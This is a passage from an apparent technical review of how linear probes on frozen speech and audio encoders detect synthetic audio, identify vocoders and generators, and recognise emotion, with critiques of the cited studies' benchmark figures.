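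The MLAAD results are consistent with this. For the ridge probes, the correlation between the margin and the share of clips detected reached 0.70, at layer 21. The correlation with the share detected never exceeded 0.36 for the distance to human speech alone, and it reached −0.43 for the distance to the nearest training generator. A correlation of 0.70 accounts for about half of the variation between generators, but it is probably a little inflated because it is the highest of all the layers.

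Part of this correlation is also built into the method. With equal covariances and a single training generator, write r for the mean of the human speech, s for that of the training generator and m for that of the new one. The margin is then

Δ = |m − r|² − |m − s|² = 2m·(s − r) + |r|² − |s|²

which is linear in m. It is the score of a very simple linear classifier that assigns each clip to the nearer mean. The margin then predicts how one linear classifier performs from the score of another on the same embeddings, so some agreement is inevitable. Unequal covariances and several training generators loosen the connection. Pagon and colleagues acknowledge that the margin shares its feature space with the probes, and they present it as a diagnostic and not as a causal account.

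### What a benchmark score measures

Pagon and colleagues conclude that a high benchmark score does not prove that specialised detectors learned anything special about forgery if a linear probe on XLS-R embeddings nearly matches them. XLS-R was trained on natural speech, without any labels for real and fake. Results were similar for video, where a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.885 against 0.898 for the best specialised detector, and for faces, with 0.797 against 0.830. They also argue that generators with large margins make a benchmark partly redundant, since their output resembles fakes that the probe can already detect. They recommend running such a probe on every new benchmark before trusting high scores on it.

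That advice is sound, but the further claim that these benchmarks mostly reward "general modality understanding" rather than forensic understanding is less convincing. A general-purpose encoder's embeddings can preserve a vocoder's phase errors, and using those errors to detect synthetic audio is forensic, even if the probe is simple. The claim would be stronger with evidence that the probes relied on something unrelated to synthesis, such as the silence at the ends of the clips.

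Ali, Adupa and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that ASVspoof 2019 is unrepresentative. Their Spoof-SUPERB benchmark, introduced in *A SUPERB-Style Benchmark of Self-Supervised Speech Models for Audio Deepfake Detection*, compares 20 frozen encoders. For each encoder, they trained a weighted mixture of all layers and a small nonlinear classifier on the ASVspoof 2019 training clips, then tested it on eight datasets. XLS-R, the best encoder on average, had an EER of 1.99 per cent on ASVspoof 2019, 14.39 on ASVspoof 5, 20.07 on In the Wild and 45.39 on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of deepfakes that circulated in 2024. No encoder had an EER below 40 per cent on Deepfake-Eval-2024.

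Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences between encoders mean little, but a rise from 2 to 45 per cent is too large to be due to chance. The pretrained encoders still helped a great deal, since plain spectral features with the same kind of classifier had an EER of 42.8 per cent even on ASVspoof 2019.

### How much depends on the encoder

*Characterizing Frozen SSL Encoders and Backends for Cross-Domain Speech Deepfake Detection* (Hurt, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2026) varies the encoder and keeps most of the rest of the detector fixed. Its detectors feed the frozen embeddings and hand-designed spectral features into a small nonlinear network with fewer than 400,000 trainable parameters, so they are not linear probes. All training used ASVspoof 2019. The table gives the EER in per cent, averaged over three runs. The 2021 collection contains compressed deepfakes.

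| Encoder | ASVspoof 2019 | ASVspoof 2021 DF | ASVspoof 5 | In the Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XEUS, frozen | 2.12 | 7.97 | 16.67 | 34.04 |
| WavLM Large, frozen | 4.47 | 9.73 | 32.08 | 31.83 |
| XLSR-53, frozen | 21.79 | 35.01 | 39.55 | 40.46 |
| XLSR-53, fine-tuned | 2.54 | 6.34 | 27.81 | 24.37 |

The frozen encoders in the table all use the same attention-based pooling, and the fine-tuned encoder uses AASIST as its classifier. Replacing XLSR-53 with XEUS more than halved the error on three of these four datasets. The difference was much smaller on In the Wild, where every frozen encoder did badly.

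The average for XLSR-53 on ASVspoof 2019 comes from three very different runs, with EERs of 10.40, 14.03 and 40.95 per cent. The runs used the same data and frozen encoder, and differed only in the random starting weights of the small network. A linear probe trained by logistic regression with a penalty on its weights avoids this problem because it has a single best solution.

XEUS has 577 million parameters and was trained on 4,057 languages, while XLSR-53 has 315 million parameters and was trained on 53 languages. Size alone can't explain the gap in their results, because WavLM Large is as small as XLSR-53 and did far better on most of the datasets. The pretraining data for XEUS also included some of the human speech used in ASVspoof 2019 and ASVspoof 5, which may have helped it. But XLSR-53 was also pretrained on the source of ASVspoof 5, and its error on that dataset was more than twice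 that of XEUS.

The choice of layer may account for part of the gap. Hurt and colleagues used the last layer of XEUS and the average of the last four layers of XLSR-53 (21 to 24). In the ranking by Beheshti and colleagues, three of the four best layers of XLSR-53 came before layer 21. XEUS did better on all five datasets when Hurt and colleagues used the last layer of both encoders, and again when they used the last four of both, but they did not try the middle layers. Using the last four layers of XLSR-53 instead of only the last lowered its average error on every dataset, so using earlier layers might have helped more.

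A poor result with one classifier doesn't prove that an embedding lacks the information. With the same training collection, WavLM Large had an EER of 32.08 per cent on ASVspoof 5 here but 17.55 per cent in Spoof-SUPERB. XLS-R had an EER of 20.07 per cent on In the Wild in Spoof-SUPERB, which Beheshti and colleagues reduced to 4.94 per cent with the encoder still frozen. They used four selected layers, learned which frames to weight most, trimmed silence, and added reverberation and noise during training. Their classifier was also nonlinear, so this doesn't show that a linear probe could do as well.

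### From one generator to another

Tests on whole datasets change the generators and the recording conditions at the same time. Rai, J and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Pre-trained Speech Encoders for Spontaneous Speech Detection*, came closer to isolating the generator's effect by taking recordings in up to nine Indian languages and having four generators synthesise the same texts. They trained a small nonlinear classifier on averaged embeddings from frozen Whisper, an encoder built for speech recognition. Each row below is a different training set with the same total number of synthetic clips, and the figures are the percentages of synthetic clips detected.

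| Training generator | F5 | OmniVoice | VITS | M4 | Two other generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F5 | 99.4 | 81.3 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| OmniVoice | 66.8 | 99.7 | 8.3 | 20.5 | 28.6 |
| VITS | 0.5 | 0.7 | 100 | 58.3 | 10.7 |
| M4 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 57.2 | 100 | 8.9 |
| All four | 97.9 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 | 51.1 |

All five classifiers labelled at least 99 per cent of human clips correctly, so this test, unlike the MLAAD test, rules out the possibility that they were calling every clip synthetic.

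The generators fall into two pairs, F5 with OmniVoice and VITS with M4. A classifier trained on F5 detected most OmniVoice clips but hardly any from VITS or M4, while one trained on VITS detected most M4 clips but hardly any from F5 or OmniVoice. Variety in the training data helped more than anything else. Training on just OmniVoice and VITS, one from each pair, detected 49.1 per cent of the clips from F5 and M4, almost as many as training on all four.

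The very low figures slightly overstate the failure because they depend on the threshold. There are so few false alarms on human speech that a researcher could lower the threshold and catch more fakes. The clips from the two generators in the last column also come from a separate collection, so they may differ from the others in more than synthesis method.

Rai and colleagues argue that a training generator transfers well if its average embedding is close to those of the unseen generators, and that its distance from human speech doesn't matter. This rule is much like the Fréchet margin. OmniVoice fits the rule, since it was the closest to both unseen generators and transferred best. F5 doesn't fit, because its classifier transferred worst even though it was the second closest to both and also ranked second on a margin computed from the average embeddings. The evidence comes from only four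 training generators, so the rule is no more than a plausible guess.

Detectors can still fail on generators absent from training when the encoder is fine-tuned. Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?*, fine-tuned four detectors on speech mixed with background sounds, either of which could be fake. When only the speech was fake, the EER was between 2.9 and 9.6 per cent for two sources also used in training. For SoulX-Podcast, a generator absent from training, it was between 36.7 and 49.5 per cent.

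They also removed one frequency band at a time from the test clips to find out which frequencies each detector relied on. For fake speech, the XLS-R detector's EER rose most, from 21.2 to 32.5 per cent, without the band below 800 hertz. The Whisper detector's EER rose most, from 23.2 to 28.4 per cent, without the 7,200–8,000 hertz band. Both detectors had the same training data, so a "synthetic" direction in one encoder may correspond to a different property of the sound than in another.

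### Sound effects and their synthetic twins

In *Doppelganger*, Ash (2026) studied sound effects such as rain, gunshots and footsteps. The main dataset pairs 10,420 real recordings of 34 kinds of sound with synthetic versions. The open generator Stable Audio Open made each version from its paired recording. A second dataset, from a 2023 competition, covers seven kinds of sound and includes synthetic clips from 37 systems, but its real and synthetic clips are not paired.

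On the paired dataset, a linear probe separated real from synthetic clips with 88 per cent accuracy using frozen embeddings from CLAP and 72 per cent using those from PANNs, a network trained to label everyday sounds. The test set has 3,065 clips of each kind, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

Probes on both encoders scored 90 per cent on the competition dataset. A probe that always answered "synthetic" would already score 84.6 per cent, because the test set has 3,851 synthetic clips and only 700 real ones. Ash does not say whether the 90 per cent is balanced accuracy.

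#### A direction for realness

Ash then trained a small nonlinear network, called the sensitive head, on top of frozen CLAP. The training pulled together clips of the same kind of sound that were both real or both synthetic. In the resulting space, the direction from synthetic to real gives every clip a realness score. The AUC, here the probability that a random real clip scores higher than a random synthetic one, depended strongly on the generator:

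| Source of the clips | Average score | AUC against real clips |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | +0.63 | |
| Stable Audio, made from a recording | −0.63 | 1.000 |
| Stable Audio, made from text only | −0.56 | 0.999 |
| ElevenLabs, absent from training | +0.41 | 0.747 |

The head perfectly separated Stable Audio clips from real recordings, even when the clips were generated from text, unlike those used in training. But it placed the average ElevenLabs clip close to the real recordings.

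The score works as a detector for Stable Audio, not as a measure of realism in the ordinary sense. Within Stable Audio's output, it had almost no relation to how faithfully a twin reproduced its source (correlation −0.10). On pairs where the head was always right, 49 listeners picked the real clip only 71.3 per cent of the time, so the head must have used traces that people often miss. Because training stretched the space to separate that one generator from real recordings, a linear probe on the original CLAP embeddings might transfer better or worse to other generators.

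#### An embedding that ignores the difference

The invariant head does the opposite. It pulls together clips of the same kind of sound and gives extra weight to pairs of one real and one synthetic clip. Ash measured the result with the silhouette. For each clip, let a be its average distance to clips from its own group and b its average distance to clips from the other group. The silhouette is the average of

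(b − a) / max(a, b)

and it is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. Grouping the clips into real and synthetic, the invariant head brought it to 0.00 on both datasets.

Embeddings with a silhouette of zero can still contain the information, because a small consistent difference barely affects distances. Frozen CLAP had a silhouette of only 0.05 on the paired dataset, yet a linear probe scored 88 per cent there.

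Ash reports that a linear probe can still tell real from synthetic audio after the invariant training. A note in the appendix gives its accuracy as 84 per cent, down from 90 per cent for frozen CLAP. But always answering "synthetic" on the competition dataset used for this test gives 84.6 per cent, so if the reported figure is plain accuracy, the probe may have learned nothing.

The study's proxy A-distance raises the same doubt. It is 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error rate of a classifier trained to separate the two groups. For the invariant head it is 1.38 or 1.39. A classifier that labeled everything in this test set "synthetic" would have an error rate of 0.154, which also gives 1.38. The value stayed at 1.38 when Ash added three standard techniques for hiding the difference, as it would if the classifier ignored its input. If the classes were balanced for these tests, both figures mean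 that a lot of information survived. Repeating the probe on the paired dataset, which has equal classes, would show whether it did.

However, for kinds of sound left out of training, the invariant head was worse than frozen CLAP at finding real clips of the same kind as a synthetic one, with an average precision of 0.19 compared with 0.40. An ordinary classifier trained on the same labels did about as badly in a related test, so Ash attributes the drop to training on fixed categories. Using emotion labels to train synthesis traces out of an emotion embedding could cause the same problem for emotions that the labels don't cover.

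### One synthetic direction or many

Pretrained embeddings seem to cluster by generator more than by authenticity. *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) presents t-SNE maps of a pretrained model's embeddings in which clips group by source and generator, while real and fake clips overlap heavily. These maps don't rule out a direction that separates real from fake clips across generators, which a linear probe could find.

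A simple model shows how a general direction could exist and still be hard to find. Suppose synthesis adds two vectors to a clip's embedding. One, c, is the same for every generator and has length 2. The other, u, is specific to the generator and has length 4. All these vectors are at right angles to one another, and clips vary around their averages with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The probe's weights point from the human average to the synthetic average of its training data, and its threshold is halfway between. On an unseen generator it gets these results:

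| Training generators | AUC, unseen generator | Unseen fakes detected (%) | Human clips correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 9 | 99 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 50 | 92 |
| Very many | 0.92 | 84 | 84 |

When a probe is trained on fakes from one generator, its weights point mostly along the trace specific to that generator. It detects that generator's fakes almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999, but catches few from any other. Training on more generators averages out these specific traces, and the part the generators share becomes more prominent in the weights.

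The lengths are illustrative, but they reproduce the general pattern of the experiments. The AUC for a single unseen generator is near Ash's 0.747, and the detection rate rises from under a tenth to about half between F5 alone and all four generators, as in Rai and colleagues' results. In real audio, F5 and OmniVoice evidently share something that VITS and M4 lack, so some directions are probably common to a family of generators.

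The published results are therefore consistent with a weak signal shared across generators and stronger signals specific to particular generators or families. They don't support the claim that a single direction is enough to detect synthetic audio in general. The shared signal could also come from how the synthetic files were prepared rather than from synthesis itself, if files from different generators were prepared in the same way. A firmer test would train a linear probe on many generators, hold out one family at a time for testing, and count false alarms on matched human clips.

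In the model, a probe tested only on the generator it was trained on would score about 99 per cent with the shared component and about 98 per cent without it. A score like the 99.81 per cent on emotion2vec is therefore consistent with a general synthetic direction, but it is evidence for one only if the test generators were absent from training.

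## Probes for vocoder and generator identity

A probe can identify which system generated a clip if each system leaves distinct artifacts, even if no single direction in the embedding space separates all synthetic speech from human speech. Vocoder artifacts are the best understood, because some of them can be derived with simple arithmetic.

### How a vocoder marks a waveform

A vocoder has to produce hundreds of samples for each column of the spectrogram. Many vocoders do this with a series of upsampling layers, each of which multiplies the number of values per second. *Upsampling artifacts in neural audio synthesis* (Pons, Pascual and colleagues, 2020) showed that these layers can add tones to the sound and copy parts of its spectrum to other frequencies.

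Liu and Liu (2026), in *Tracing Decoder Artifacts for Compact Synthetic Speech Screening*, calculate where the tones should appear. A common upsampling layer, the transposed convolution, inserts s − 1 zeros between input values and filters the result with learned weights h. If the input has a constant level μ, the output repeats every s samples, and its value at position r in the cycle is

y_r = μ · (h_r + h_{r+s} + h_{r+2s} + …)

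With s = 2 and weights of 0.5, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, the two sums are 0.8 and 1.0. The layer turns a constant input of 1 into 0.8, 1.0, 0.8, 1.0 and so on, which is a constant plus a faint tone. The tone vanishes only if the sums are equal, and the layer's design does not guarantee this. The tone's frequency equals the layer's input rate, and for larger s there can also be tones at multiples of that rate.

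The third upsampling layer of OpenVoice, a voice-cloning system, receives 5,512.5 values a second, so it can add a tone at 5,512.5 hertz. CosyVoice 2's vocoder instead ends by predicting a short spectrum for every four samples and converting these spectra to sound with an inverse Fourier transform. At 24,000 samples a second, this can leave tones at multiples of 6,000 hertz. A 2,000-hertz ripple from the previous layer can produce another tone at 12,000 − 2,000 = 10,000 hertz. Liu and Liu found narrow peaks near both 6,000 and 10,000 hertz in the average spectrum of 200 CosyVoice 2 recordings. Resampling the audio for emotion2vec removes the higher peak and keeps the lower one.

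The vocoder must also supply what the mel-spectrogram omits. Two vocoders can generate different phases for the same spectrogram and so produce different waveforms. The spectrogram also loses high-frequency detail because mel bands widen with frequency. In a typical 80-band spectrogram that reaches 11,000 hertz, a band near 7,000 hertz is more than 500 hertz wide. A voice with a pitch of 120 hertz has at least four harmonics in that band, and the spectrogram records only their combined energy. The vocoder fills in the missing detail based on its training, so its trace depends on its training as well as its design.

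An encoder can represent such a trace even if it has never processed synthetic speech. A steady hum in the unmasked frames of a clip helps emotion2vec fill in the masked ones, and a steady tone from a vocoder resembles a hum. Pretraining may therefore encourage features that respond to vocoders, although this is inferred from the training objective, not measured. Beheshti and colleagues expect vocoder traces mainly in an encoder's early layers and irregular prosody in the late ones. If they are right, a probe on the last layer detects only the part of the trace that the later layers preserve.

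### Vocoder fingerprints

Yan, Yi and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "vocoder fingerprints" in *An Initial Investigation for Detecting Vocoder Fingerprints of Fake Audio*. They synthesised Chinese speech with eight vocoders, from the older Griffin-Lim method to neural ones such as WaveNet and HiFi-GAN, and kept the rest of the generator fixed. A neural classifier trained on 25,600 clips identified the vocoder in 28,000 test clips with an F1 score of 99.99 per cent. None of the test speakers appeared in the training data, so the classifier could not have relied on memorising which voice went with which vocoder.

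That classifier used spectral features with equal resolution at all frequencies. With mel-based features, which are coarser at high frequencies, the same network scored 98.35 per cent. Averaged over four kinds of classifier, the gap was wider, with 97.5 per cent for the equal-resolution features and 94.0 per cent for the mel-based ones, as one would expect if part of the trace is in the high-frequency detail. The eight programs may also have differed in incidental settings, such as output level, which would make the task easier.

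Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Distinguishing Neural Speech Synthesis Models Through Fingerprints in Speech Waveforms*, asked whether the acoustic model leaves a trace as well. The acoustic model is the part of the generator that turns text into a spectrogram. They trained all the acoustic models and vocoders on the same English recordings, then trained a neural classifier on spectral features in several set-ups:

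| Classifier's task | Training clips | Test clips | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocoder design | four designs, one trained copy of each | same copies | 98.44 |
| Vocoder design | four designs, one trained copy of each | copies with another random seed or batch size | 91.20 |
| Copy of one vocoder design | four copies that differ only in random seed | same copies | 95.73 |
| Vocoder | one acoustic model | another acoustic model | 98.42 |
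| Acoustic model | one vocoder | same vocoder | 99.79 |
| Acoustic model | three vocoders, evenly mixed | same vocoders | 98.99 |
| Acoustic model | one vocoder | two other vocoders | 10.05 |

The third row shows that two vocoders with the same design and training data can be told apart if they started from different random weights. A classifier can still recognise the design in a new copy nine times out of ten.

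Zhang and colleagues conclude from the last row that the vocoder's fingerprint can hide the acoustic model's. The classifier failed there, with an F1 score of 10 per cent and a recall of 25 per cent, which is what it would get by putting nearly every clip in one of four equal classes, here probably the three acoustic models and human speech. But the acoustic model's trace had not disappeared under the new vocoders. In the row above, the classifier identified the acoustic model almost perfectly through three different vocoders, because its training data included all three. A new vocoder seems to shift the features so much that a rule learned with another one stops working. Training on the three mixed vocoders and testing on a fourth would show whether more varied training data solves the problem.

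A new acoustic model barely affected the vocoder score, so the vocoder's trace doesn't depend on the acoustic model in the same way. The vocoder could also be identified in moderately degraded audio. The F1 score was 98.17 per cent with white noise 10 decibels below the speech, and 86.03 per cent with half a second of reverberation.

The vocoder's dominance makes it harder to trace a generator, because users can swap one vocoder for another. In *Traceable TTS*, Zhao, Niu and colleagues (2025) therefore train the F5-TTS generator together with a detector, so that the generator's spectrograms carry a pattern the detector can recognise whichever vocoder turns them into sound.

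### Naming the generator from frozen embeddings

Source tracing is the task of identifying which system generated a synthetic clip. In *Anchoring the Unknown*, Neamtu, Mihalache and colleagues (2026) took embeddings from layer 4 of a frozen Wav2Vec2-BERT, an encoder trained on 4.5 million hours of speech. They averaged the embeddings over each clip's frames and fitted a logistic regression to the averages. The classifier identified the correct system out of 120 text-to-speech systems for 98.16 per cent of test clips.

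The clips came from MLAAD, which covers 51 languages, and Neamtu and colleagues split them at random. A system that produces only one language or one voice can be partly identified by that language or voice, so the score of 98 per cent is probably too high as a measure of synthesis traces alone. Splitting the clips by voice takes extra work because MLAAD has no speaker labels. *Multilingual Source Tracing of Speech Deepfakes* (2025) sorts 11,700 MLAAD clips into artificial "speakers" by clustering their speaker embeddings, which allows a separate test on voices that are rare or absent in training.

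*Alethia* (2026) reports a similar score, 98.8 per cent, on 17 classes from ASVspoof 5, one of them human speech. It used a nonlinear classifier on its own frozen encoder.

The generator probe on emotion2vec scored only 75.01 per cent, against 96.25 per cent for the vocoder probe. The number of classes can't be the main reason, because Neamtu and colleagues reached 98 per cent with 120 classes. Similarity between classes matters more. When they merged versions of the same system, such as Llasa-1B and Llasa-3B, the number of classes fell only to 110, but the error rate fell from 1.84 to 0.41 per cent, evidently because most of the errors had been confusions between those versions.

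Generators that share a vocoder are relatives of this kind. Suppose a dataset has four generators, two with their own vocoders and two that share one. A probe that recognises every vocoder but has to guess between the two generators that share one scores (100 + 100 + 50 + 50) / 4 = 75 per cent. The match with the real score is a coincidence, since the true make-up of that dataset is unknown, but the example shows that one ambiguous pair can lower accuracy this much. Zhang and colleagues' classifier could tell such generators apart, so their waveforms differ. Either emotion2vec's embeddings lose much of that difference, or the probe had too few clips to find it.

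#### Encoders for emotion and tone of voice

Girish, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) suspected that encoders built for paralinguistic information, meaning how something is said, would be especially good at source tracing. In *Source Tracing of Synthetic Speech Systems Through Paralinguistic Pre-Trained Representations*, they averaged the last-layer output of each of ten frozen encoders and trained small networks to identify the generator from it. The table gives the accuracy of their simpler network, which has two hidden layers, for five encoders. The first test covers 19 systems from ASVspoof 2019, and the second covers 12 from CFAD, a Chinese dataset.

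| Frozen encoder | Trained for | ASVspoof 2019 (%) | CFAD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRILLsson | paralinguistic tasks | 92.53 | 78.91 |
| x-vector | speaker recognition | 89.46 | 76.85 |
| ECAPA-TDNN | speaker recognition | 85.17 | 74.29 |
| wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned | emotion recognition | 72.59 | 70.53 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | general speech | 46.24 | 51.37 |

Fine-tuning wav2vec 2.0 for emotion raised the probe's accuracy at identifying the generator by 26 points on one collection and 19 on the other. Training an encoder to recognise emotion therefore does not necessarily remove information about the generator, and may make it easier to detect. Part of the gain could come from the choice of layer, because the last layer of the original wav2vec 2.0 may be poorly suited to identifying generators.

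Girish and colleagues attribute TRILLsson's lead to each generator's characteristic pitch, rhythm and intonation. They didn't test this by altering those properties, and the speaker encoders did nearly as well, which suggests that timbre could also identify the generator. The ASVspoof scores also need caution, because Girish and colleagues pooled the collection's training, development and evaluation parts before dividing the clips into five folds. The parts have different speakers, and most systems occur in only some of them, so recognising a voice rules out many systems. CFAD's official split avoids this pooling, and four of the five encoders in the table scored lower on CFAD.

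#### Neural codecs

Some newer generators have no vocoder in the usual sense. Instead, a language model predicts the tokens of a neural codec, a network that compresses audio, and the codec's decoder turns the tokens into sound. In *Towards Neural Audio Codec Source Parsing*, Phukan, Girish and colleagues (2025) use frozen embeddings to estimate a codec's settings rather than identify it by name. These settings are its sampling rate, bits per second and number of quantizers, which are the successive rounding steps in the compression.

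Estimating the settings would help with unfamiliar codecs because it describes them, while a classifier can at best label them "unknown". One of the two datasets in the study has six codecs for training and five others, including DAC and SoundStream, that appear only in the test. But six codecs are very few for learning a numerical relationship. A network could learn to recognise each codec and output its memorised settings, and for a new codec it would then output the settings of the most similar-sounding known codec. Phukan and colleagues also resample all clips to 16,000 samples a second, so the network has to infer higher sampling rates indirectly.

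### Copy synthesis in a speaker embedding

None of these studies shows how much of an embedding's shift comes from the vocoder rather than the earlier stages. Kato (2026) does so for speaker embeddings in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*. Kato examined whether software can match a cloned voice to the right person among 1,168 Japanese voice actors, and why clones of enrolled actors often fell below the similarity threshold set on real recordings.

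Kato made 2,640 clones with seven synthesizers: Irodori-TTS, five versions of GPT-SoVITS, and Seed-VC, which converts one person's speech into another's voice. The embeddings came from two frozen encoders with the same architecture. One was the standard ECAPA-TDNN, trained on mostly English interviews, and the other was trained on recordings of Japanese voice actors.

The clones clustered by the person they imitated and only weakly by synthesizer. A clone's nearest neighbour was another clone of the same person 96 to 99 per cent of the time. A linear probe, balanced over the seven synthesizers and tested on new speakers, still separated real from cloned speech with a balanced accuracy of 86 per cent on ECAPA-TDNN and 73 per cent on the Japanese encoder.

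Kato then looked for the cause of this difference by removing one possible explanation at a time:

| Control | ECAPA-TDNN (%) | Japanese encoder (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Real against cloned speech, all synthesizers | 85.7 | 72.9 |
| Both limited to 7,000 hertz and compressed as MP3 | 86.5 | 69.7 |
| Files with background music left out | 85.8 | 78.6 |
| Irodori-TTS, different words | 89.9 | 84.8 |
| Irodori-TTS, same words | 88.6 | 80.7 |
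| Seed-VC, different words | 93.5 | 87.0 |
| Seed-VC, actor's own recording converted to the same voice | 89.6 | 81.9 |

Seed-VC's self-conversion keeps the words and prosody of the original, but the probe still detects it easily, so differences in words or prosody cannot explain most of the shift.

To test the vocoder's effect, Kato passed 800 real segments from 200 speakers through the exact BigVGAN v2 model that Seed-VC uses. A probe separated these copies from the originals with only 58 to 62 per cent balanced accuracy. Another probe, trained on real and cloned speech, labelled 16 to 21 per cent of the copies synthetic, barely more than the 13 to 18 per cent of real recordings from the same speakers that it mislabelled. This probe therefore relied mostly on something other than the vocoder to detect clones.

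The self-converted clones are the fairest comparison because they come from the same generator as the vocoder and match their originals in content. Under the Gaussian model, in which accuracy is Φ(D/2), the 58 to 62 per cent accuracy for the vocoder alone corresponds to a distance D of 0.4 to 0.6 between the classes. The self-converted clones' 81.9 and 89.6 per cent correspond to 1.8 and 2.5. The vocoder alone therefore moves the embeddings about a sixth to a third as far as the whole generator does.

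That estimate could be too low. In copy synthesis the vocoder gets a perfect spectrogram, while in Seed-VC it gets a predicted one, whose errors it may amplify. The estimate also covers only one vocoder, a recent one, and the other synthesizers may finish with decoders that leave stronger traces.

Most of the shift must then come from the stages before the vocoder, and much of it is specific to each synthesizer. When Kato left Seed-VC or Irodori-TTS out of the training data, the probe's accuracy on the omitted system fell from 80–93 per cent to 53–71 per cent. Girish and colleagues' results with ECAPA-TDNN are consistent with this. Kato found that clones hardly cluster by synthesizer, but a trained classifier could still identify the generator from embeddings of this type because it can use small differences that are not apparent from the distances between embeddings.

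#### Why emotion embeddings may differ

A speaker encoder is trained on labelled recordings to give one person similar embeddings across many microphones and rooms. This discourages features that respond to recording equipment, and may also discourage features that respond to vocoders, because a vocoder's trace resembles an effect of equipment. emotion2vec's pretraining did not discourage such features.

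The vocoder could therefore explain a larger share of the shift in emotion2vec than in ECAPA-TDNN. The 96.25 per cent vocoder score is consistent with this but does not prove it, since that probe may have relied on traces from earlier stages. The probe also identified which vocoder produced a clip, rather than separating copies from originals.

Kato's control would be easy to repeat on emotion2vec. A score near 60 per cent for copies against originals would mean that the probe identifies the vocoder mainly through the generators that use it, while a score near 100 would mean that the vocoder leaves a strong trace of its own. Neither result would show whether the trace affects an emotion classifier, but Ge and colleagues found that copy synthesis hardly changed emotion recognition.

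### What a closed-set score says about unseen systems

All the identity scores so far are closed-set, except those from tests with new acoustic models and vocoders. In closed-set identification, every test clip comes from a system in the training data, and the classifier assigns each clip to one of those systems. It would also assign a clip from a new vocoder to a known system, perhaps with high confidence. In open-set identification, the classifier can label a clip "unknown", usually when its confidence falls below a threshold.

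High closed-set accuracy doesn't guarantee that the threshold works. Neamtu and colleagues kept 20 systems out of training, used ten to set the threshold so that it caught 95 per cent of their clips, and tested it with the other ten. The last column gives the share of clips from known systems that each method wrongly called unknown, with the merged classes:

| Method on the same frozen embeddings | Closed-set accuracy (%) | Known clips called unknown (%) |
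|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 95.15 | 66.90 |
| Logistic regression | 99.59 | 16.51 |
| Proxy-Anchor | 99.76 | 2.04 |

Proxy-Anchor is a training method that learns a linear projection in which each system's clips cluster tightly around one point. It identifies known systems only slightly better than logistic regression does, but it is far better at rejecting new ones. If 50 of 1,000 clips come from new systems and the detection rate is 95 per cent, both methods catch about 48 of them, but logistic regression also wrongly flags 157 clips from known systems, while Proxy-Anchor flags 19. Fewer than a quarter of the clips flagged by logistic regression would therefore come from new systems, compared with about 70 per cent of those flagged by Proxy-Anchor.

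A source can also be "unseen" in several ways. In *Open-Set Source Tracing as Compositional Factors via Structured Prototypes*, Rubio, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) define a source by its architecture, its training data and a remainder that includes the random seed. A new source may combine a familiar architecture with familiar data for the first time, or one or both may be new. They trained a network on 24 sources from MLAAD and tested it on 64, of which 43 were new. With a standard training method, the network reached an F1 score of 95.1 per cent on familiar sources in the closed-set test and 75.5 per cent on new ones, even with five example clips of each source to compare against. Using separate parts of the embedding for architecture, training data and the remainder raised the score on new sources to 81.4 per cent.

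A classifier's accuracy on a new generator depends partly on what that generator shares with the ones in the training data. Liu and Liu built a real-versus-synthetic detector from measurements of the spectrum, including peaks at the frequencies where decoders should leave tones, and tested it on each of seven generators after training on the other six. The EER was 0.014 per cent for CosyVoice but 6.7 per cent for MeloTTS. They did not trim silence or equalise loudness, so recording differences may have helped the detector in every test. But the human clips were the same each time, and the error still varied nearly 500-fold between generators.

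## Probes for emotion

An emotion probe can lose points because of doubtful labels as well as a poor embedding. The score of 59.86 per cent on emotion2vec has at least seven possible explanations, and several of them may hold at once. Each calls for a different test:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| The clip does not express its label | Listeners name the emotion without a hint | They miss it too |
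| Listeners disagree | Several listeners label each clip | The probe's errors fall mostly on disputed clips |
| The embedding lacks the information | Fit a flexible classifier to many more clips | It does no better than the linear probe |
| The information is present but not linear | Fit linear and nonlinear classifiers to the same clips | The nonlinear one does much better |
| The information is in another layer | Probe every layer | Another layer scores higher |
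| Averaging removed it | Combine the frames in other ways | The score rises |
| Each generator has its own code for emotion | Fit a separate probe for each generator | The separate probes beat the joint one |

Proving that information is missing is harder than proving that it is there. If the emotions are equally common, the best accuracy that any classifier could reach from an embedding e is

A* = E[max_k P(k | e)]

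which is the probability of the most likely emotion given the embedding, averaged over clips. No probe's true accuracy can exceed A*, so a high score on new clips proves that the embedding contains the information. A low score leaves open whether A* is low or the probe is poor.

### Emotion in human speech

The emotion score is not unusually low by the standards of human speech. Ma and colleagues trained their small two-layer classifier on frozen emotion2vec embeddings from many collections. The last column of the table corrects the balanced accuracy for chance:

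| Collection | Speech | Emotions | Balanced accuracy (%) | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBESCO | acted, Bangla | 7 | 90.96 | 0.89 |
| RAVDESS | acted, English | 8 | 82.86 | 0.80 |
| SAVEE | acted, English | 7 | 82.30 | 0.79 |
| IEMOCAP | acted dialogues, English | 4 | 72.69 | 0.64 |
| EMOVO | acted, Italian | 7 | 62.97 | 0.57 |
| MELD | television, English | 7 | 28.03 | 0.16 |
| M3ED | television, Mandarin | 7 | 26.98 | 0.15 |

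The seven-class probe on Ge and colleagues' mixed human and synthetic clips has a corrected score of 0.53, slightly below the score on EMOVO and far above that on the television dialogues. The choice of clips evidently affects the score at least as much as the choice of encoder.

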